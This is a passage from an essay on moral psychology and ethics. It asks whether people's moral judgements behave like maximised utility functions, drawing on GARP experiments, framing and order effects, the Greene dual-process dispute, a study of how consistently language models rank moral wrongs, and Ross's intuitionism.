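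Each person answered 21 versions of the question, which varied the number of soldiers at risk from two million to seven million and the number saved per civilian killed from just over one to seven. Everyone then answered the same 21 versions in a different framing. In the basic framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. About half the participants saw the basic framing second.

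Because every civilian death saves more than one soldier, minimising total deaths would always require killing as many civilians as the question allowed, while a strict ban on killing civilians would require sparing them all. But 71 per cent of people chose something in between at least once. In the basic framing, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so three times or more, which is hard to explain as accidental clicks.

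People also avoided contradictions, although 21 questions leave plenty of room for them. In one example, the contradiction takes three choices to appear:

1. Someone spares 2 million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers when she could have spared 1 million and saved 4 million.
2. With different numbers at risk, she spares 1 million and saves 3 million when she could have spared none and saved 7 million.
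3. In another version, she spares none and saves 7 million when she could have spared 2 million and saved 3 million.

Her first choice implies that 2 million of each is at least as good as 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers, which is better than 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers. Her second implies that 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers is at least as good as no civilians and 7 million soldiers. Her third implies that no civilians and 7 million soldiers is at least as good as 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, which is better than 2 million of each, so her choices form a circle. Guzmán and colleagues count every contradictory pair in such a circle, including each option's contradiction with itself, so these three choices produce at least 15 violations.

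Depending on the framing, 71 to 78 per cent of participants had no violations. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Other simulated people responded to the numbers as real participants did on average, but the computer drew their answer to each question separately. They did little better, with a median of 45 violations in the basic framing.

The headline figure includes people whose answers could not violate GARP. In the basic framing, about three in ten always gave the same extreme answer, either sparing all the civilians or saving all the soldiers. The people who compromised are a better test, and between 58 and 64 per cent of them had no violations, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of simulated people who were perfectly consistent apart from a single random mistake.

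### The fitted function

Guzmán and colleagues also looked for a formula that would reproduce the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, the formula is:

v = (α · c^(σ−1))^(1/σ) + ((1−α) · s^(σ−1))^(1/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people exchange one group's lives for the other's when the rate of exchange changes. In the basic framing, α was 0.61 and σ was 1.99. If we round σ to 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

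v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

Suppose six million soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves two of them, so that killing three million civilians would save every soldier. These are some of the possible answers:

| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Total deaths (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.99 |
| 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.03 |
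| 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.53 |

For every additional civilian spared, two more soldiers die. The score is therefore highest when sparing one more civilian would add as much to it as saving two more soldiers, which happens when s is about 2.56 times c. Since s must also equal 6 − 2c, the highest score comes from sparing about 1.3 million civilians and saving about 3.4 million soldiers. Compromises score well because the square roots make the first lives saved in either group count for more than later ones.

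The weights changed with the framing. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose to 0.80, and maximising the function in the same case would spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers. When the civilians had supported the war, the weight fell to 0.49, and maximising the function would spare about 1 million civilians and save about 4 million soldiers. Most individuals shifted towards protecting those who had not consented. In 69 per cent of cases, a person never let more members of a group die when they were unwilling than when they were willing.

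Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a "moral trade-off system", which evolved because our ancestors often faced conflicting duties. A man who has caught too few fish, for example, might have to choose between stealing from a neighbour and letting his sick brother go hungry. On their account, one part of the system weighs the conflicting values and builds a function that scores options, another works out the available options, and a third picks the one with the highest score. This happens unconsciously, and the person is aware only that one option feels most right.

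The mind builds this function afresh for each situation and then discards it. In support, the researchers point out that 78 per cent of participants changed some of their judgements between framings. Of these, 49 per cent had no violations in either framing, and 86 per cent had at most seven in each. One permanent function with consent as an extra input could also describe these results, but the mind would still have to recognise that consent matters before it could maximise anything, just as the guest had to know that taking the last apple is rude. So the experiment supports the descriptive claim for one problem with two countable goods, but it gives little reason to think that people have a single formula for all their values.

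The evidence that the process is unconscious is also weaker than the evidence that people are consistent. The researchers argue that nobody could compromise without violations by conscious reasoning, since it might mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons between options, or by following an inflexible rule. But suppose someone always goes halfway, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. If every intermediate option is available, she will never violate GARP, because the halfway point always maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. She can follow this rule consciously without remembering any of her earlier answers. The rule can't explain all the results, since on average people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some compromisers may have used a rule like it.

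Consistency in a survey may also be a poor predictor of consistency elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China each make 22 investment choices in an experiment, and compared these choices with the meat and vegetables they had bought over two years. People who came closer to obeying GARP in the experiment did not come closer to obeying it in the supermarket. In a separate group of 302 customers, consistency was moderately correlated across experimental tasks about risk, giving and food. Consistency may therefore depend partly on the kind of task, and someone who answers 21 survey questions about a war consistently may be less consistent about promises to her friends.

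### The dispute with Greene

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who has used his research to question how far we should trust moral intuitions, explains dilemmas differently. According to his *dual-process theory*, most people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others because the thought sets off an emotional alarm, even though slower reasoning about the number of lives favours pushing him. In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that dilemmas feel intractable because the alarm works as an absolute demand, which the mind can't weigh against other considerations. They called for experiments on this.

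Guzmán and colleagues thought they had run the decisive test. They reasoned that if the ban on killing civilians were absolute, people in the war dilemma would either obey it or override it completely, and compromise only by mistake. Greene objected in a letter to the journal, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can…* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromise. He cited earlier work in which he and Amitai Shenhav found that people respond to the numbers at stake and integrate emotional reactions with judgements about the greater good.

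In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that Greene had missed their main point, that people's compromises were consistent with one another. Someone can respond to the numbers and still make many inconsistent choices, as the simulated people with a median of 45 violations did. They also argue that Greene's work with Shenhav measured how acceptable people found extreme options and does not describe a process for choosing the best compromise. They conclude that no version of the dual-process theory can explain their results.

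That conclusion is too strong, because a dual-process theory can produce consistent compromises. Suppose the emotional alarm lowers an option's score a little for each civilian killed, reasoning raises it for each soldier saved, and the person picks the option with the highest score. If the effect of each extra death or rescue changes in the right way, the person will compromise consistently, and the score will be a utility function with two inputs. The experiment counts against an absolute alarm, at least for most people in this dilemma, but it can't show whether the weights come from emotion, reasoning or something else.

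Greene himself wrote in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision", though he thought studies of people with brain damage still supported two distinct processes. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers usually infer the process from the answer. They count anyone who would sacrifice one person to save five as having reasoned about consequences, although she might have answered at random or reasoned in some other way. The same problem arises in the war dilemma, where someone might spare every civilian because she respects a ban on killing them or because she gives soldiers' lives very little weight.

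### When people don't give the same answer twice

GARP applies to quantities that people can trade at a rate, and most moral values don't come in such quantities. To test judgements about loyalty or respect, researchers can ask which of two wrongs is worse and check whether the answers are transitive. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs. If someone judges each pair once, her answers can form about 2.1 million patterns, of which only 5,040 are transitive.

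But people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A circle might then come from an occasional mistake or a change of mind, even if the person had a transitive ranking each time. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, therefore tested three models of how often someone should pick each option:

- In the *weak utility model*, she has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes, but for every pair she follows the ranking at least half the time.
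- A stricter version also gives her one fixed ranking but allows far fewer mistakes.
- In the *general random utility model*, her ranking varies from one judgement to the next, but each ranking she uses is transitive.

The weak utility and random utility models were each consistent with the answers of all 28 people in the study. The stricter version did poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the random utility model, so people's priorities seem to be orderly at any moment but not fixed. This is like using a set of utility functions, as in the charity example, except that the person uses one at a time.

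The random utility model allows a person's usual judgements to form a cycle even though none of her rankings does. Suppose someone ranks cruelty, cheating and disloyalty in that order, from worst to least bad, 40 per cent of the time. She uses each of three other rankings 20 per cent of the time: cheating, disloyalty, cruelty; disloyalty, cruelty, cheating; and disloyalty, cheating, cruelty. She will then judge cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty, each 60 per cent of the time.

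Fitting these models is also easier than obeying GARP. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every answer would pick each option half the time, and so would fit both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The participants were evidently not tossing coins, because most ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Still, 28 people is a small sample, and the failure of the strict model means that few of them can have applied a single ranking reliably.

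### What averages can hide

Researchers usually estimate how often a person prefers one option by pooling many of her answers. Pooling can create an order that was never there, as in this invented example with two sets of stories about the same three wrongs:

| | Cruelty worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Cruelty worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of stories | 100% | 100% | 20% |
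| Second set of stories | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The most common answers in each set form a cycle, and neither set fits the weak utility model or the random utility model. The average of the two sets fits both models and ranks cruelty as worst, then cheating, then disloyalty.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found this in four of the five AI language models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used the same seven kinds of wrong as Regenwetter and colleagues. One pair compared a boy who lays traps for stray cats with an ambassador who jokes abroad about how stupid his fellow citizens are. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so the researchers could measure how strongly it favoured either answer without asking repeatedly. They used six sets of stories and presented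 every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted the weak utility model, 13 fitted the random utility model, and 8 fitted a strict model in which choices follow one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time. Changing the stories might reasonably change a ranking, since some betrayals are worse than others, but merely reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people's moral judgements can also reverse depending on how researchers ask for them.

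When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's answers, four of the five language models fitted both the weak utility and random utility models. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people do. But none of Gemini's 12 separate sets of answers had fitted the random utility model, and the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. The language models weren't allowed to reason before answering, so the results may not carry over to ones that do. However the answers are produced, averaging can create a fit to the random utility model that the separate sets lack, and sets that all fit it always have an average that fits too.

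Human studies are open to the same error to different degrees. Guzmán and colleagues counted GARP violations separately for each person in each framing, so averaging can't explain why so many people had none. But they fitted their function to the average answer to each question, so it is open to this error. Suppose half of a group always spares every civilian and the other half always saves every soldier. With six million soldiers at risk, the group's average answer is to spare 1.5 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, a compromise that nobody in the group chose. Most of the real participants did compromise, but the function's weight of 0.61 and square roots may not describe any one of them. Andreoni and Miller gave a similar warning about their students, whose choices ranged from perfectly selfish to perfectly equal.

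The results for the 28 people are harder to assess. Regenwetter and colleagues analysed each person separately to avoid mixing different people's values, but pooling one person's answers to different stories could still hide circles within the separate sets of answers. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask each person about exactly the same pairs many times. People might then remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

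## Where does the fit between judgement and function break down?

In the experiments on sharing tokens and on deaths in war, most people chose as if they were maximising some utility function. This is not very surprising, because almost any smooth way of valuing things roughly fits a simple formula within a narrow range of situations.

### Why a formula fits familiar cases

Suppose a person's valuation v depends on several things, x1, x2 and so on, and is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps or sharp corners. Let a be a situation she knows well. For any situation x close to a, calculus gives:

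v(x) ≈ v(a) + w1(x1 − a1) + w2(x2 − a2) + …

Each weight w is the rate at which v rises, starting from a, when only the thing it applies to increases. So her valuation is close to a weighted sum near a, whatever shape it has elsewhere.

Suppose she scores a society by multiplying its welfare by its liberty, and both now stand at 10. The score is 100. Near this point, an extra unit of either value adds about 10, so both weights are 10. According to the weighted sum, a reform that swaps some liberty for the same amount of welfare makes no difference. Her own score falls, slightly at first and then steeply:

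| Units of liberty swapped for welfare | Welfare | Liberty | Weighted sum | Her score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Doubling the size of the reform quadruples the error. In the last row, the weighted sum is the same for a dictatorship as for the present society, although she thinks the dictatorship is worthless.

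The 200 units for a broken promise are a weight of this kind. That weight came from a judgement about everyday promises, and there is no reason to expect it to work for a promise on which a city's survival depends. A good fit in familiar cases is also weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Someone who actually added welfare and liberty would nearly agree with this woman about every small reform, and would noticeably disagree with her only about a large one.

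The argument assumes that people have a smooth valuation. An absolute ban or a threshold creates a jump in the valuation, and no weighted sum approximates it well on both sides of the jump.

### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, offer a psychological reason why following rules and adding up welfare both work well in everyday life. They think much of moral judgement aims at arrangements that everyone affected would agree to. Ideally, people would negotiate each case, but they rarely have the time. Instead they imagine what the others would accept, rely on earlier agreements, or adopt reusable general standards. Some of these standards are rules about acts, such as keeping promises, and others weigh up people's welfare. On this account, Ross's duties and the utilitarian's sums are often quick ways to approximate the same agreement.

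Levine and colleagues use John Nash's theory of bargaining to work out what people would agree to. Nash argued that rational bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if the talks failed. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, which the first can cash for $1 each and the second for $2 each. Giving them all to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The product is highest when they take five each, which gives 5 × 10, or 50. A split of six and four gives 6 × 8, or 48. Anyone who follows the rule "share equally" gets the same answer without doing the arithmetic.

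In less equal circumstances, the rule and the bargain give different results. Suppose a token is worth $1 to both people, but the second will receive $4 if the talks fail and the first will receive nothing. The product of their gains is now highest when the first takes three tokens and the second takes seven. Many people would still prefer an equal split, and think it wrong to exploit someone who would get nothing if the talks failed. Levine and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't readily explain this judgement. They also set aside people's condemnation of victimless acts and parents' sense of duty to their children.

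If people have adapted their shortcuts to everyday life, a function fitted to everyday judgements should fail mainly in unusual cases. But judgements also shift when the case stays the same and only the question changes. How much this matters depends on the cause. If people apply a stable function inconsistently, their errors should go in both directions. If they make a systematic mistake, their errors will go mostly in one direction, but they should withdraw one of their answers when they see the two together. If the answers shift in one direction and people have no grounds for preferring either answer, there may be no function behind their judgements.

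### How researchers ask

Landy and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people, using pairs of stories about killing. In one story, someone kills a person directly and violently to save many others. In the other, someone kills a person indirectly to save only a few. People who saw the stories separately thought the direct killing was worse, but people who saw them side by side thought the indirect killing was worse.

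*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from an earlier version of this work, in which the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five. When the two were rated separately, the average moral rightness rating was 0.13 for the direct killing and 1.32 for the indirect killing. When they were rated side by side, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The second gap is tiny, so the safest conclusion is that the preference for indirect killing disappeared.

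The effect was larger when choosing was compared with *matching*. Some people chose which killing was more right, while others did a matching task, filling in a missing number so that the two killings were equally right. Someone who writes that the direct killing would have to save 20 people to match the indirect one implies that it is the better act when it saves 100. By this measure, people favoured the direct killing in 92 per cent of pairs when matching, but in only 60 per cent when choosing. In another study, 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 86 per cent of pairs when matching and 53 per cent when choosing or rating, so about a third of their judgements must have changed.

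In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) found the same pattern with less gruesome material. Participants compared programmes for treating an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared them a symptom such as migraine or chest pain. People favoured saving more patients in 85 per cent of pairs when matching and 60 per cent when choosing or rating. Lemli and Landy suggest that vivid features, such as pain, dominate when people choose or rate, while having to give a number makes them think about numbers.

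The effect extends to judgements about duty. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, asked 115 people how strongly they believed the killings were forbidden, permissible or required, and found that the answers reversed when the task changed. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, had already studied how some tasks focus people on moral rules and others on consequences.

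Noise can't explain these shifts, because they mostly go one way. Neither set of answers is clearly a mistake, because people see both acts whether they choose or match. In experiments where only some people see both stories, those people have more to go on. Here, neither task is obviously the fairer test. People may give violence too much weight when they choose, or too little when they match. Someone who treats the blank as an arithmetic problem may not be making a moral judgement. Still, this finding counts more heavily against a stable function than any other experimental finding here. Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgements "in the moment". We could fit a function to all the answers by making the task one of its inputs, but nobody thinks the task affects how justified a killing is.

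### A third option that nobody wants

Sen's dinner guest had a reason to change his choice when a second apple appeared. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) looked for changes of choice that few people would defend. In one of their problems, people must choose a rescue plan for a small town hit by a hurricane. Plan A has a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30 per cent chance of saving 33. In one version of the problem, a third plan, called a *decoy*, has a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than plan A. In the other version, the decoy has a 25 per cent chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than plan B.

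Few people want the decoy, so it shouldn't affect how they choose between A and B. But some people chose A when the decoy made A look good and B when it made B look good. Among 51 students, this happened in about 10 to 15 per cent of pairs, and reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer.

Hao and Lewis then tried a wider range of dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, or whether to buy a more expensive laptop from a company that treats its workers better. In an experiment with 475 adults, 22 to 23 per cent of pairs reversed towards the option that the decoy favoured, but 15 to 23 per cent reversed in the opposite direction. In another experiment with 456 adults, 9 to 10 per cent reversed towards the favoured option and 4 to 5 per cent reversed in the opposite direction.

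The opposite reversals give a rough measure of noise, since the decoy can't have attracted people to the option it made look worse. Subtracting them leaves a net decoy effect of zero to seven percentage points in the first experiment and about five in the second. People in the second experiment gave the same answer to both versions about 80 per cent of the time, though they saw both in one session and may have remembered their first answer. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the design, which assumed that people would consider a man who robbed someone to help his sick child a better candidate for release than one who did it to help a sick parent. Anyone who ranked those motives the other way would not have seen the intended decoy as inferior.

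Hao and Lewis do not think these reversals show irrationality. They favour a model in which people try to maximise a function but can only estimate each option's value roughly. Someone who is unsure how good plan A is may reasonably rate it slightly higher because it clearly beats another plan. In a version with bets instead of lives, the students who reversed more often in this way chose bets with higher expected winnings. This pattern did not appear when lives were at stake, so there is less evidence that the strategy helps with moral choices.

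People are also this inconsistent when they choose investments. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets with uncertain returns. Only 20 of them made choices that fully satisfied GARP. For at least two thirds, though, shrinking every budget by less than a tenth would have removed the contradictions. Someone who thinks that shoppers and investors have utility functions but apply them imperfectly can say the same about people who choose between rescue plans.

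### Order, wording and the passage of time

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. If moral judgements are unsteady because people lack practice, the philosophers should have done better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed up this study in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

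The order in which people consider two cases can change how they judge them. In one study's pair of cases, someone either flips a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Among people who considered the switch first, 24 per cent gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who considered the push first. Most of the change was in ratings of the switch. On a scale of badness from 1 to 7, its average rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the average for the push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. Some of people's disapproval of the push seems to have carried over to the switch.

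Philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as everyone else's. In a group of 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts the same if the switch came first and 56 per cent if it came second. For about half of them, a trapdoor replaced the push. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected. Making some participants wait 15 seconds and consider other ways of describing the case roughly doubled the time they took but didn't reduce the effect of order. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the finding about philosophers.

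The order of the cases had a less reliable effect on which principles philosophers endorsed. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch case first later agreed that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the push case first. The later study found no such difference.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when they were described by how many would die.

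This looks like a mistake, because "200 will be saved" and "600 will die" describe the same result. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw. But people's choices on that problem, which used the opposite wording, were closer to an even split, perhaps because they noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent.

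The order effect is harder to classify. Most of the philosophers already knew this kind of case, so they probably learned little from the first one that would improve their judgement of the second. Few would say on reflection that the order matters morally, so at least one of the two patterns of answers must be wrong by their own standards. But we have no reason to trust one order over the other to show their real view. Each pattern could come from a perfectly good function, and the first case seems to influence which one people use.

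*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, finds that some cases produce stable judgements and that order mainly affects marginal ones. It also finds signs that researchers have left less striking results unpublished, though the effect of order still seems real. The evidence that disgusting smells or films change moral judgements looks much weaker, and several attempts to reproduce it have failed.

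Judgements also change when nobody tries to influence them. In an online study, 288 people, nearly all British, rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49 per cent changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as the psychologist Erik Helzer and his colleagues found in 2017.

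Changes made for good reasons would not be a concern, but less than a fifth of the moves from one side to the other came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. When 241 of these people returned for a third round, those who had changed before were more likely to change again. The changes look like noise around a stable view, since someone close to the borderline will cross it often. A psychologist who used one such dilemma to classify people as utilitarians would classify about one in seven differently a week later. Averaging over many dilemmas would help, although averages can create an order that none of the separate answers has.

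### Numbers that make no impression

A person who values lives should care how many an action saves, yet people often respond as if the number hardly mattered. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, the groups offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and offer an amount that reflects how the picture makes them feel.

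A function with a cap would give much the same answers. If saving 2,000 birds achieved nearly all the value of saving birds, saving another 198,000 would add almost nothing. But people with such a function would still be almost indifferent between the programmes when they saw them together. Lemli and Landy describe evidence against this from the psychologist Arvid Erlandsson. When his participants considered programmes for helping people in need one at a time, they rated them about equally however many people the programmes helped, but the numbers made a large difference when they saw the programmes side by side.

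This suggests a mistake in judging, because people see what they missed as soon as they have something to compare. It is hard to tell whether 2,000 birds is a lot without knowing how many others are at risk. But comparison helps only with numbers that people can grasp. Someone who weighs fifty years of torture against 3^^^3 dust specks is already comparing two options. Comparing 3^^^3 specks with a million might convince her that 3^^^3 is worse, but it wouldn't give her a clear idea of how much worse.

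### Refusing to trade

Some people won't name a price at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied *taboo trade-offs*, which set something people regard as sacred, such as a life or a friendship, against something ordinary, such as money. He and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy called Johnny, or on the hospital's other needs. Readers were outraged if the administrator chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved Johnny after long deliberation than if he did so at once. But when he had to choose between Johnny and another sick child, they thought better of him for taking his time.

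In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term *protected values* for values that people say they would not trade for any benefit. In their surveys, people who held such a value often also ignored quantity. They might say that causing one species to go extinct was as bad as causing a hundred to go extinct. They also tended to get angry at the idea of a trade-off and to deny that one was necessary.

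A refusal to trade can be consistent with a utility function. If someone always spares civilians, however many soldiers die as a result, her choices are consistent, and a function that gives civilians a large enough weight will fit them. The conflict arises under risk, as it does with absolute bans. Parents who say that no benefit could justify a child's death still drive their children to the beach, despite the small risk of a fatal crash, so either they don't hold the value absolutely or they violate it each time they make the trip.

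Baron and another colleague, Sarah Leshner, later found that many people who make such claims accept trade-offs when the harm is small or unlikely, and that some change their minds after trying to think of counterexamples. For these people, "never" was an exaggeration, and a function with a very large weight might describe them well.

The way researchers ask also affects how often people refuse. In one of the studies Landy and colleagues presented in 2023, some people said whether it would be right to kill one person directly to save 50 others, and on average they approved in 4.02 of six stories. Others stated the smallest number of lives saved that would make the killing right, and on average they gave 50 or less in 5.55 of the six. Refusals therefore fell by more than three quarters when people had to give a number. Asking for a number may have helped people see what they really thought,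 but it may also have pressured those who believed no number would be enough into giving one.

Refusing to calculate can also have a moral purpose. People trust a friend partly because she doesn't work out what betraying them would be worth. A utility function could assign a high value to being that sort of person. She could then satisfy the function only by not consulting it, which is possible if the function is a criterion of right rather than a decision procedure. But Johnny's hospital has a fixed budget, so an administrator who refuses to compare money with lives still makes that trade-off when he decides how many transplants to fund.

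### When no answer seems right

The cases so far are mostly ones people can picture. Richard Ngo, who has written on philosophy and artificial intelligence, thinks the problem is worse in cases far from ordinary life. He uses the term *moral indefinability* for his view that no theory can give acceptable answers to every dilemma and also be simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules.

Ngo starts with intuitions about cases and intuitions about what a moral theory should be like, such as that it should apply the same principles everywhere. He thinks the two kinds will turn out to conflict. Most people believe that killing children is terrible but that choosing not to have any is fine. Many also believe that human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened because everyone chose not to have children. If not creating people is never a loss, it is hard to say what would be so bad about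 this kind of extinction. If it is a loss, every childless couple seems to have done something regrettable.

A theory could use one principle for choices that affect fewer than a million people and another for larger ones, but there is no good reason to draw the line at a million. It could also leave some questions unanswered, or use terms too vague to settle them. Ngo would rather accept flaws like these than give up the judgements about cases. He adds that many moral concepts have no precise boundaries anyway. Anyone is unlikely to find the exact point at which a person's mood becomes contentment, just as nobody can say exactly when a large flat rock on stilts becomes a table.

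This view has some mathematical support. We can learn from everyday judgements roughly how to weigh small changes to the lives we know. The woman who multiplied welfare by liberty and the person who added them nearly agreed about small reforms, so everyday judgements alone could hardly show which of them was right about dictatorship. Total and average welfare likewise rank outcomes differently only when the number of people changes. If intuitions about very large populations are unreliable too, we may have no way to choose between the two measures.

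None of this rules out a correct function. The construction claim allows a function to have thousands of terms and to use different principles once the number of people involved reaches a million. Ngo's argument is a greater threat to the explanatory claim, because an arbitrary cut-off can hardly explain why an act is right.

The best reply is to use the judgements people would make after ideal reflection instead of the ones they make now. Someone who had all the facts, made no errors of reasoning and had as long as she needed to think might reach a definite view about extinction. Her present uncertainty would then be like that of someone partway through a calculation that has a right answer.

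Ngo objects that there is no single ideal version of a person. Someone might reach different views depending on whether she reflects alone or with friends, and in a calm mood or a compassionate one. The order effects make this worry more concrete. If ethicists judge the switch differently after thinking about the push, a person who begins with extinction may end up with different principles from one who begins with a childless couple. The experiments can't show whether this would happen under ideal reflection, because they involve only a minute or two of thought. Years of reflection might remove the influence of the starting point or reinforce it. Ngo adds that even an ideal thinker might conclude that some moral questions have no precise answer.

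A defender of ideal reflection can allow that reasonable routes of reflection may end in different places. She can assign a utility function to each end point and accept only the verdicts that all the functions support, as in the charity example. Every reasonable route would lead to the verdict that it is right to stop and help the victims of the accident. The routes might lead to different verdicts on whether it would be a tragedy if the last generation chose to have no children, and she would then have to leave that question open.

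## What does intuitionism offer in place of a formula?

Ross would not have been surprised that thoughtful people are unsure about hard cases. In his view, we can be certain of a few general duties but never of what we ought to do in a particular situation. Ross started with seven prima facie duties and did not claim that the list was complete:

- *fidelity*: keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth that we make by joining a conversation;
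- *reparation*: making up for the wrongs we have done;
- *gratitude*: returning services to those who have helped us;
- *justice*: bringing people's happiness into line with their merit;
- *beneficence*: making other people better off;
- *self-improvement*: becoming more virtuous or better informed;
- *non-maleficence*: not harming others.

Ross then reduced the seven duties to five. He thought that a just distribution is good in itself, as are virtue, knowledge and pleasure, so he could treat justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce as much good as possible. He therefore did not object to maximising as such. He thought we ought to do whatever produces the most good when we have no special obligations to anyone.

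The woman at the roadside must either break her promise to her friend or leave the accident victims without help, so each option is prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another. If she caused the accident, reparation also counts in favour of helping, and if the friend once rescued her from debt, gratitude also counts in favour of keeping the appointment. The right act is the one with "the greatest balance" of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which in the original case is helping the victims.

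### What is self-evident and what is not

Ross thought the general duties are self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics, though not obvious to us from birth. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that any two things and two more must make four. In the same way, we first see that a particular promise counts in favour of an act, then that another does, and finally that any promise does. Someone mature enough to understand the principle needs no proof of it, and Ross thought none was possible.

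It is not self-evident what the woman at the roadside should do, because each option has features that count for it and features that count against it, as well as effects she can't foresee. She can't deduce the answer from the list either, because there is no principle for weighing these features against each other. Ross compared this to judging a poem. We may see that one image is beautiful and one line is clumsy, but we can't deduce from this how beautiful the whole poem is. Our verdicts on cases are therefore only "probable opinions", and someone who does the right thing is partly lucky.

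The order in which philosophers consider cases can affect their verdicts. This is less of a problem for Ross, who did not claim to be certain about particular cases, than for anyone who does. But it is still a problem for him, because he thought the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics.

Later intuitionists have claimed less certainty. Robert Audi calls a principle self-evident if understanding it adequately justifies us in believing it. Such a principle need not be obvious, and there may also be a proof of it. Michael Huemer, in his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*, starts from the rule that it is reasonable to believe things are as they seem unless we have grounds for doubt. We rely on this rule whenever we trust our eyes or our memory, and Huemer sees no reason to make an exception for moral intuitions. The rule gives an intuition only provisional support,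 and we seem to have grounds to doubt a verdict that changes with the order in which cases are presented.

### Moore's maximising intuitionism

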